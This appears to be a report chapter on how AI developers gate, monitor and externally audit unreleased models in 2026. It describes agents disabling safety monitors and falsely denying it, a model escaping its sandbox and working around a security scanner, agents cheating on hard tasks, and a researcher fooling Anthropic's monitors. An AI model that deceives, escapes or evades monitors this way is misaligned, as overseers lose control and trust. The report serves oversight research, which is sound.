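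The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off. The company said it did not yet have "a satisfying explanation" for them. The agents may have followed their instructions too literally, or they may have a particular tendency to avoid oversight.

Literal-mindedness explains the removal of the monitor fairly well, since the reference program did not have one, but it is a poor explanation for the false denial. In both cases the agent had considered whether to preserve the safeguard, so neither simply overlooked it. Still, two cases are too few to establish a general tendency, and coding agents also make false statements about work unrelated to monitoring.

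OpenAI is developing evaluations to investigate this. One useful comparison would give agents the same instructions but vary which component they could remove. If an agent removes a safety monitor about as often as it removes a harmless performance log, it is probably copying the reference too closely. If it removes the monitor much more often, or lies more often about having done so, a tendency to evade oversight is the better explanation.

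A monitor should run outside the code and permissions that the agent controls, so that the agent can't delete it while editing a program. The system that launches new software should not start anything without the monitor. The monitor can also send a regular signal to a separate system, which raises an alarm when the signal stops. This check would catch a missing monitor whether an agent disabled it on purpose, an agent misunderstood an instruction, or an engineer forgot to switch it on.

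## Staged access before release

Monitoring and stop rules limit the damage an agent can do once it is running. A developer can also limit the damage beforehand through staged access, which means giving a model more tools, permissions and users one step at a time, with a check, or gate, before each step.

Giving a new model to a few employees first limits the damage from harmful behavior that testing missed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model does something harmful once in every 2,000 hours of work on average. If 2,000 employees each use it for 50 hours in the first week, the company should expect 50 incidents that week. If only 20 employees use it at the same rate, the company should expect one incident every two weeks, and the chance of at least one within four weeks is about 86%. Staff can then withdraw the model while the damage is small, but only if monitoring detects the incident.

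### Five gates

Much of the public detail about gates between stages comes from OpenAI, whose *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) with a safety review before a model moves to the next. During research, when OpenAI knows least about how a model will behave, the company relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. As the model gains access to real systems, the company relies more on the model's alignment.

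Access widens at five points within these stages. The table gives the developers' stated policies, which can differ from what they do.

| Gate | What the developer checks | What follows a failure | Who documents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Security of the training environment, and behaviour in smaller runs | The run waits | OpenAI |
| Before tools or live internet | Whether the isolation withstands attacks by the company's own models | The work stays paused or offline | OpenAI |
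| Before staff use | Alignment tests, and monitoring of tool use | Access stays narrow, or the company withdraws it | OpenAI |
| Before outside testers | The testers' security and network settings | OpenAI recommends controls but states no penalty | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Before release | Dangerous capabilities, and whether safeguards are adequate | The company limits, delays or cancels the release | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind |

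METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three developers' policies. All three set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are inadequate, and they typically call for evaluations during training and before and after deployment.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. But OpenAI writes only that the advisory group "may" review decisions about moving a model between stages, so it is unclear which decisions reach the group. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic took high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. Google DeepMind sent its plans to internal councils when a model reached an alert threshold.

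### Holding back a training run

OpenAI applied the earliest gate in the summer of 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided workload by workload what else could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

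OpenAI was also evaluating Astra, then an upcoming model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), staff concluded on 6 August, after a few days of results, that they could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from a general instruction. The next day, the company announced that it was pausing any Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls. It did not confirm the Critical rating until 1 September, so waiting for confirmation would have let that work continue for more than three weeks.

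Pausing individual workloads let OpenAI move safety and alignment research into the new environments first, but a significant number of workloads were still waiting on 18 August. The largest planned RL run was also on hold while staff studied model behaviour and tested safeguards in smaller runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the largest run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and still held back some smaller experiments.

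The hold is good evidence that OpenAI will delay valuable work, but weaker evidence about the standard it applied, because neither the August post nor *Path to Astra* gives a test result that would have kept the run on hold. If staff set a pass mark before seeing the results, they cannot lower it later to fit them.

### Going offline

In September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, which led to a broader pause. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October.

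OpenAI changed its training setup during the pause and now trains frontier models with stored and indexed web pages instead of live internet access. *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so they need stronger containment than released models.

Before resuming frontier AI training, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the new environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's own services. They also escaped from sandboxes, reached the internet and communicated with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws its agents found.

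Using OpenAI's strongest models as attackers is a much harder test than checking that a connection is closed. According to The Tribune, though, the company reported only that it had found no easy way for agents to get online and hide it from its monitoring. There may still be routes that are hard to find, or that monitoring would detect only after an agent had used them. METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, and said in October that they had not verified the company's repairs.

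OpenAI intends to keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it did not specify which safeguards must improve, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. A restriction is easier to lift under commercial pressure when the developer hasn't stated the conditions for lifting it.

### Opening a model to staff

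Internal deployment exposes a model to real files, accounts and users, and can reveal behaviour that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. A limited group of staff were using it under monitoring when it began doing things the company's existing tests had not revealed.

In one internal evaluation, the model found a significant improvement on a public benchmark that measures how few steps it takes to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them to a public GitHub page. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent about an hour finding a way past its sandbox to make the submission. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, it tried to obtain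 other systems' private solutions and openly explained that it was working around a security scanner that had blocked it.

OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leaked method was harmless, but OpenAI could not take it back, and could not have taken back a more sensitive one either.

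OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use and built new tests from the incidents. It had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained this model to remember them. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can still lead to an unacceptable outcome. The monitor can pause a session and ask the user to review it.

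OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company rated everything they missed as low severity. It restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks of use.

Staged access worked well here, since a small group found the problem before the model reached more people. The replay is less convincing because it used a small set of known situations, and the model did not necessarily misbehave again in each one. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, which had no effect only because it timed out. A low severity rating may be fair for damage confined to one machine, but the timeout was luck and should not count as evidence that the safeguards work.

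The monitor also lets the user decide whether to continue, and the user wants the task finished. That seems acceptable for minor alerts. If the AI system tries to leave the sandbox, someone without a stake in the result should decide.

Transformer reports that an OpenAI employee known as Roon saw it as a good sign that the company had withdrawn a popular system even though doing so hurt its own research. The article also notes that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened, and two months after celebrating the same model's mathematics without mentioning any misbehaviour. Other developers could not learn from the incident during that time.

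The new monitoring also did not cover every use of OpenAI's models. The day after publishing its account, the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which had happened during evaluations without this kind of monitoring. A company can control a model carefully in one part of its operations and much less in another, so a gate has to apply to each way of running the model.

For Astra, OpenAI added a mandatory set of alignment tests before broader internal deployment. This was sensible, but tests alone might not have caught the earlier model's behaviour. Anthropic's tests, for example, missed the most concerning early behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview.

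Formal policies cover staff use of models less fully than release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has released and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. When OpenAI (2026) announced the framework in May, it said that the document addresses particular legal duties and that the company's internal practices go further. The stricter requirements for staff use are therefore mostly promises that the company can change on its own.

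### Outside testers and release

A model is as capable on an outside tester's computers as on its developer's, so it needs equally strong isolation there. In August, OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to outside testers for high-risk work on Astra. Requiring those controls for access would be safer, given that one testing firm's open network affected four developers.

A developer can release an AI system while restricting access to some of its capabilities, as OpenAI did with Astra. OpenAI decided the safeguards were good enough for a general release, but initially limited the most advanced hacking capabilities to a small group of testers. It planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems.

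OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to misuse with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed about a fifth as often, but a user can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but the risk from repeated attempts helps explain why OpenAI also used separate classifiers and limited who could use the full capabilities.

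Other tests examined what Astra would do without a malicious user. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test involved in the July break-in, and added tempting targets outside the assignment. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. This is a large improvement, though OpenAI designed both the training and the test with the July break-in in mind.

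Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned these safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

Later in September, OpenAI shelved the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the new model was less honest than Astra about what it had and had not done, and more often acted without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

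The decision shows that alignment can get worse from one model to the next, even within a month. It also shows the value of comparing a model with its predecessor, since staff can see a decline without agreeing on an absolute standard. A bad model would still pass this comparison if its predecessor was equally bad.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the decision was part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. Customers do not want an agent that misreports its work, so OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. The August pause is stronger evidence that the company will give something up for safety. OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through more RL, which would return it to the earliest gate.

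### What a safety case contains

A gate needs a way to combine test results, sandbox checks and monitoring records into a decision. A safety case does this by setting out the argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. AISI recommends safety cases for determining whether a system meets the thresholds in a developer's safety framework.

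*Safety cases for frontier AI* uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic suggests a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It considers a mathematical guarantee probably infeasible and says a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages.

In a hypothetical example, a team wants to continue an RL run for two weeks, during which agents will make a million attempts at tasks.

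**Claim:** the expected number of attacks on outside systems during those two weeks is no more than 0.1.

One argument is that an attack can happen only if an agent tries to leave its sandbox, the sandbox fails, and monitoring misses the escape or catches it too late.

| Step | Evidence | Failure rate | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents rarely try to leave | No attempts in 30,000 test runs | 1 in 10,000 | Training changes the model |
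| The sandbox usually holds | No escapes in 300 attacks by a strong model | 1 in 100 | One wrong setting opens every sandbox |
| Monitoring stops escapes in time | Staff stopped all 30 staged escapes | 1 in 10 | The model leaves its plans out of its reasoning |

The failure rates come from a standard rule of thumb. If nothing goes wrong in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. Multiplying the three rates by the number of attempts gives the figure in the claim:

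1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 0.1

The monitoring has the weakest evidence behind it, but if it failed completely, the expected number of attacks would rise only to 1. That number would rise to 10 if a wrong setting opened every sandbox, or if training made agents try to leave in one attempt in 100.

The weakest part of the case is the claim that agents rarely try to leave the sandbox. Staff can retest an unchanged sandbox during the run, but RL is meant to change the model, so the evidence about its behaviour starts going out of date as soon as training continues. The team could add to the case a promise to repeat the 30,000 tests at every new checkpoint and stop the run if any agent tries to leave.

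A safety case for a finished model can rest on claims about the results of its training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers systems trained by having AIs argue against each other. The developer must show that training has roughly reached a stable balance between the debaters, and that a system at that point makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases. It must also show that the error rate will stay below a set limit in use, and that errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes. Claims about completed training cannot justify starting it, so a case for an early RL run has to depend more on containment and monitoring.

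On 28 September 2026, during its pause, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier RL run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* groups its guidelines under technical safeguards, operations and investigations of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's long-term aim is for the documents to be full safety cases, but it doubts that such cases can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

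thezvi was unsure that the proposal would be enough, but thought that carrying it out fully would be a vast improvement. By 18 November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. It had also engaged four outside organisations whose first assessments would complement them, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Seven weeks is a short time in which to develop such a demanding practice, so the early cases may be closer to structured documents than to anything an aviation regulator would accept. They could still be useful, because a written argument gives reviewers specific claims to attack.

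### Rising capability, rare faults and competition

A model can pass the safety tests required to start a training run and then become more dangerous during that run. OpenAI's records show agents probing their surroundings more often as one training run went on. One response is to divide the run into shorter parts, with a test before each. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking warning signs of misalignment across training steps and using them to decide whether to continue. If escape attempts rose a hundredfold during a run, a team that tested only at the start would miss the rise, while a team that tested daily would train for at most a day at the higher rate before the next test. More frequent testing costs more, and it cannot rule out a sudden change between two tests.

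OpenAI has also suggested setting gates at particular levels of capability. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common thresholds for the industry, with developers showing that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each one. The first would focus on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

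perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word or piece of a word that actually came next. If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity takes little compute to measure and improves fairly smoothly in pretraining, so developers could forecast when a model will reach a threshold. It is much less suitable for the RL runs that have caused most of the problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies, according to InfoCom, a Greek news site relaying TechCrunch's reporting. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures. The company proposes using other evaluations alongside perplexity,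 and these would probably matter more for agents.

Any test can miss rare behaviour. Astra did not attack the forbidden targets in OpenAI's tests, but in October one of its agents removed a monitor from a program and denied it. This did not contradict the tests, which covered something else, but a reader could easily have taken their results as evidence of good behaviour in general.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. OpenAI studied models that often metagame, which roughly means reasoning about the test instead of the task. Surprisingly, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. These results support using tests to compare models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, more than they support treating a test score as the rate of misbehaviour in real use.

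Letting a small group of staff use a model before release exposes it to real tasks that test designers did not think of, but reveals only fairly common behaviour. If 20 employees use the model, a fault that occurs once in 200,000 hours of use would probably go unnoticed for years. Only wider use would reveal it, so developers need to keep monitoring the model after release and remain able to withdraw it.

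Competition gives developers a reason to weaken their gates. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for this change is that a careful developer that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But under such a rule, developers would be least likely to pause when the race is close, which is when they have the strongest reasons to cut corners.

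Developers have still paused since then. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses took up about a third of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October, although they covered different work. OpenAI still released Astra during that period. According to InfoCom, Anthropic has delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and says the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. These delays show that a leading company can withstand a pause of weeks, but nobody has yet tested whether one would stop for six months while a rival caught up.

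OpenAI cites what it gave up by pausing in September as a reason for common standards, since it could not know whether other companies were taking similar care. Gates that applied to every leading developer would reduce the disadvantage of being cautious. OpenAI's November proposal leaves open how to enforce such gates and what part governments would play.

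## Outside checks on unreleased systems

A developer that sets its own gates also runs the tests and decides whether the model has passed. Most of what outsiders know about the incidents of 2026 comes from the companies whose models caused them. Before release, outsiders have no public product to test, so to check a company's account they need evidence that only the company holds.

### What an outsider needs to see

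In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, METR described what an independent investigation would require. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators should be able to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data to find out how often similar incidents happened during training. A more thorough investigation would also remove parts of that data and retrain to see whether the behaviour changed. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests starting with narrower investigations to establish the basic facts.

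A model's test scores cannot replace these records, because internal use can produce behaviour that no test covers. Run logs show what the model did, and saved checkpoints help establish when a behaviour began. Sandbox tests show how far the same behaviour could have spread. The incident record needs to include alerts that staff reviewed and dismissed, since OpenAI's alert of 27 June turned out to be one of the most important facts about the break-in.

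Interviews matter partly because outsiders cannot ask for a log they don't know exists. Even the company may not know about all the records it has. Anthropic, for example, later found that its first search for incidents had missed a set of transcripts.

The outsider also has to be competent and free to report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong, and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports the other two conditions: access that includes information on how the company trained its models and how its safeguards work, and freedom to publish.

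### METR's study of unreleased models

METR argued in 2025 that checks just before release come too late. In May 2026 it published its first Frontier Risk Report, on what AI agents could do inside the companies that build them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how their staff used the models.

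In the study, METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into what agents were able to do, whether they would try, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them. It measured ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. To judge whether agents would try, it relied mostly on 44 real incidents from published reports, its own tests and private reports from companies. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment.

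METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, usually to finish the task or to look as if they had. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). An agent that cheats to finish a task might also take extra computing power to do so. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

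#### Three weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct test of safeguards took place at Anthropic, where METR's David Rein spent three weeks with access to internal systems. He played a misaligned Claude and tried to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. METR reports that he disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had been able to read his notes and brainstorming, as they can read most of a model's reasoning. METR therefore thought current models would find it very hard to do what he did.

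Rein also compiled 16 strategies that would work against the monitoring and 16 that would not. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. This is reassuring, but the test is small. A model that guesses at random will usually get between 11 and 21 right, and one with a true accuracy of 65% will average about 21, so the test could easily miss a moderate ability.

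He estimated that Anthropic would catch a misaligned model within days, or weeks at most, because the model would need many separate actions to do anything important. 80,000 Hours adds that Anthropic was fixing the weaknesses as he found them, one within a day. Anthropic and OpenAI also had a protection that did not depend on monitors, since they required a second person's approval before anyone could access a model's weights.

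#### What the study could not settle

No outsider tested the other three companies' monitoring in this way, so the findings about them depend more on what the companies told METR. For example, the companies said they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. An honest company could say this and still be wrong about the effect of its training, as Anthropic's accidental exposure of reasoning to its reward code shows.

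The companies also controlled what evidence the public could see. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's own posts, explains that METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved the non-public evidence that METR could disclose. The companies had no editorial control over METR's conclusions, but readers cannot check some of the evidence behind them.

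The July break-in tested one of METR's assumptions within two months. METR had found, reassuringly, that agents could not hide from an active investigation, but OpenAI wasn't conducting one for most of the weeks in which the agents used their message board. The agents had not, however, started a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had launched the runs itself.

One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research ran a similar exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new weaknesses, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers were not free to say so if it did.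 The researchers said they expected more transparency next time.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A three-week visit shows a company's defences only as they were during those weeks. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a more lasting arrangement, with outside evaluators embedded in the company and given access like an employee's. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day. At the end of the month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

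Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Accenture was an odd choice for a test of independence, since the two companies already do business together. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the companies have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

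The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is much stronger. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

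METR has shown that it will disagree with Anthropic in public. In May it reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic has since given METR more access, which counts in the company's favour.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

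- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far. A second assessment, of monitoring, is agreed only in outline.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

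Some of the access is good. METR can choose its own priorities within the selected run, query checkpoints and read training transcripts. Apollo will have a team of six at the company for four months. It will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. These are the right claims to check because they concern the steps of a safety case that are hardest to establish from outside.

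The restrictions on talking to employees are more worrying. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack. Apollo's terms, as thezvi quotes them, also prevent it from publishing what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

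OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It may do so, but for now the programme falls short of what Altman promised in September, because assessors who can speak only to approved employees and cannot read their messages will learn much less than employees do.

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story. OpenAI disputes this, and nobody outside the company can tell who is right. But staff who believe the account will be careful about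 what they tell assessors, whether or not it is true.

### What the law requires before release

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer at its invitation. California, New York and the European Union also have rules that apply to some models before the public can use them.

| Rules | Who is covered | Which stage | What must be reported or audited | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million | Internal use and release | Published safety framework; summaries of internal-use risk assessments to the state; critical incidents within 15 days. No compulsory audit | January 2026 |
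| EU, Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, safety and security chapter | Companies that sign it and offer models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Development, for models headed for the EU market, and release | Safety framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office; outside evaluation, with exceptions; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Duties under the AI Act from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
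| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Internal use and release | Published safety framework; safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |

California's law is the most explicit about unreleased models. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments they have made of the risk from internal use. Anthropic complies through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers sabotage and loss of control. Developers write the standard the state will judge them by, so a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one.

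The law also defines incidents narrowly. Catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is hurt. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would have to qualify under another heading, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. That heading excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test was such an evaluation.

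The EU's code is voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. It calls for lighter tests at set points during development and a fuller assessment before a model goes on the market. It also comes closest to making outside checks compulsory, because signatories normally have to use independent evaluators. They can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they can't find qualified evaluators.

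Reporting deadlines would have changed little in July. OpenAI disclosed the break-in the day after it realised its own agents were responsible, sooner than any rule in the table requires. The delay came from not realising this earlier. A deadline starts only when a developer learns of an incident, so it doesn't help the developer find one, and may even give it a reason not to look very hard.

### Should checks be compulsory?

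One argument for compulsory checks is that a developer's tests can harm outsiders. OpenAI's evaluations harmed Hugging Face, which had no say in how they were run and could not have inspected them. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident, and that, as far as they know, the only people who examined this one did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, examine the systems and work with groups like METR.

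Companies did publish their own incidents, often in embarrassing detail, and this is the best argument that voluntary disclosure works. OpenAI, for example, voluntarily released a technical report that included its mistaken decision of 27 June. But METR's 44 cases included some that companies had reported only in private, and OpenAI was slow to disclose its model's unauthorised GitHub submission. Outsiders cannot tell how much remains unpublished. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleged in the lawsuit that the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

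Security is a serious objection to wider access. A detailed account of a weakness in monitoring could help an attacker or a later model trained on that account. Evaluators can also be attacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and, separately, probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with access to several companies' unreleased models would be a very attractive target.

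This is a good reason to limit publication but a much weaker reason to keep inspectors out, since a public authority can receive a full report in confidence. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But unlike a bank, a developer can currently choose its examiner and end the examination.

Rules also become outdated quickly. A limit based on training compute may miss a smaller model that RL has made dangerous, and a list of required tests written in 2025 would probably not have included one for agents that coordinate through a package service. A law could avoid much of this problem by specifying which records developers must keep and show, such as run logs, checkpoints and the incident record, and letting inspectors choose the tests. Compliance would still take time and money, which would burden small developers most.

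IAPP (2026) thought the chance of a federal AI safety law might be remote even before the November election. After the break-in, lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois called on the leading companies to form a voluntary, industry-wide safety pact, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports.

### Models that never reach a customer

The present rules leave a large gap around unreleased models, such as the OpenAI research model behind most of the July attack. California's duty to publish a report on a new model begins when a developer makes the model available to others, so it would not have applied to this one. The EU's duties depend on a model going on the market.

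The California and EU rules do not require developers to get outside approval before they start a training run, connect a model to tools or give staff access to it. California will receive summaries of internal-use assessments, but developers design and carry out these assessments themselves, so the summaries are weak evidence for anyone who doubts the company. Developers below the size thresholds have fewer obligations or none, even if they build an agent with faulty goals and test it on an open network.

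Employees are the other source of information, and the law protects them only in part. California forbids retaliation against staff with safety responsibilities who report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but this protection doesn't cover reports to private evaluators. For example, an engineer at a California developer who notices a message board on a package service is protected if they report it to the state and the danger is grave enough, but not if they tell a METR researcher working in the same office.
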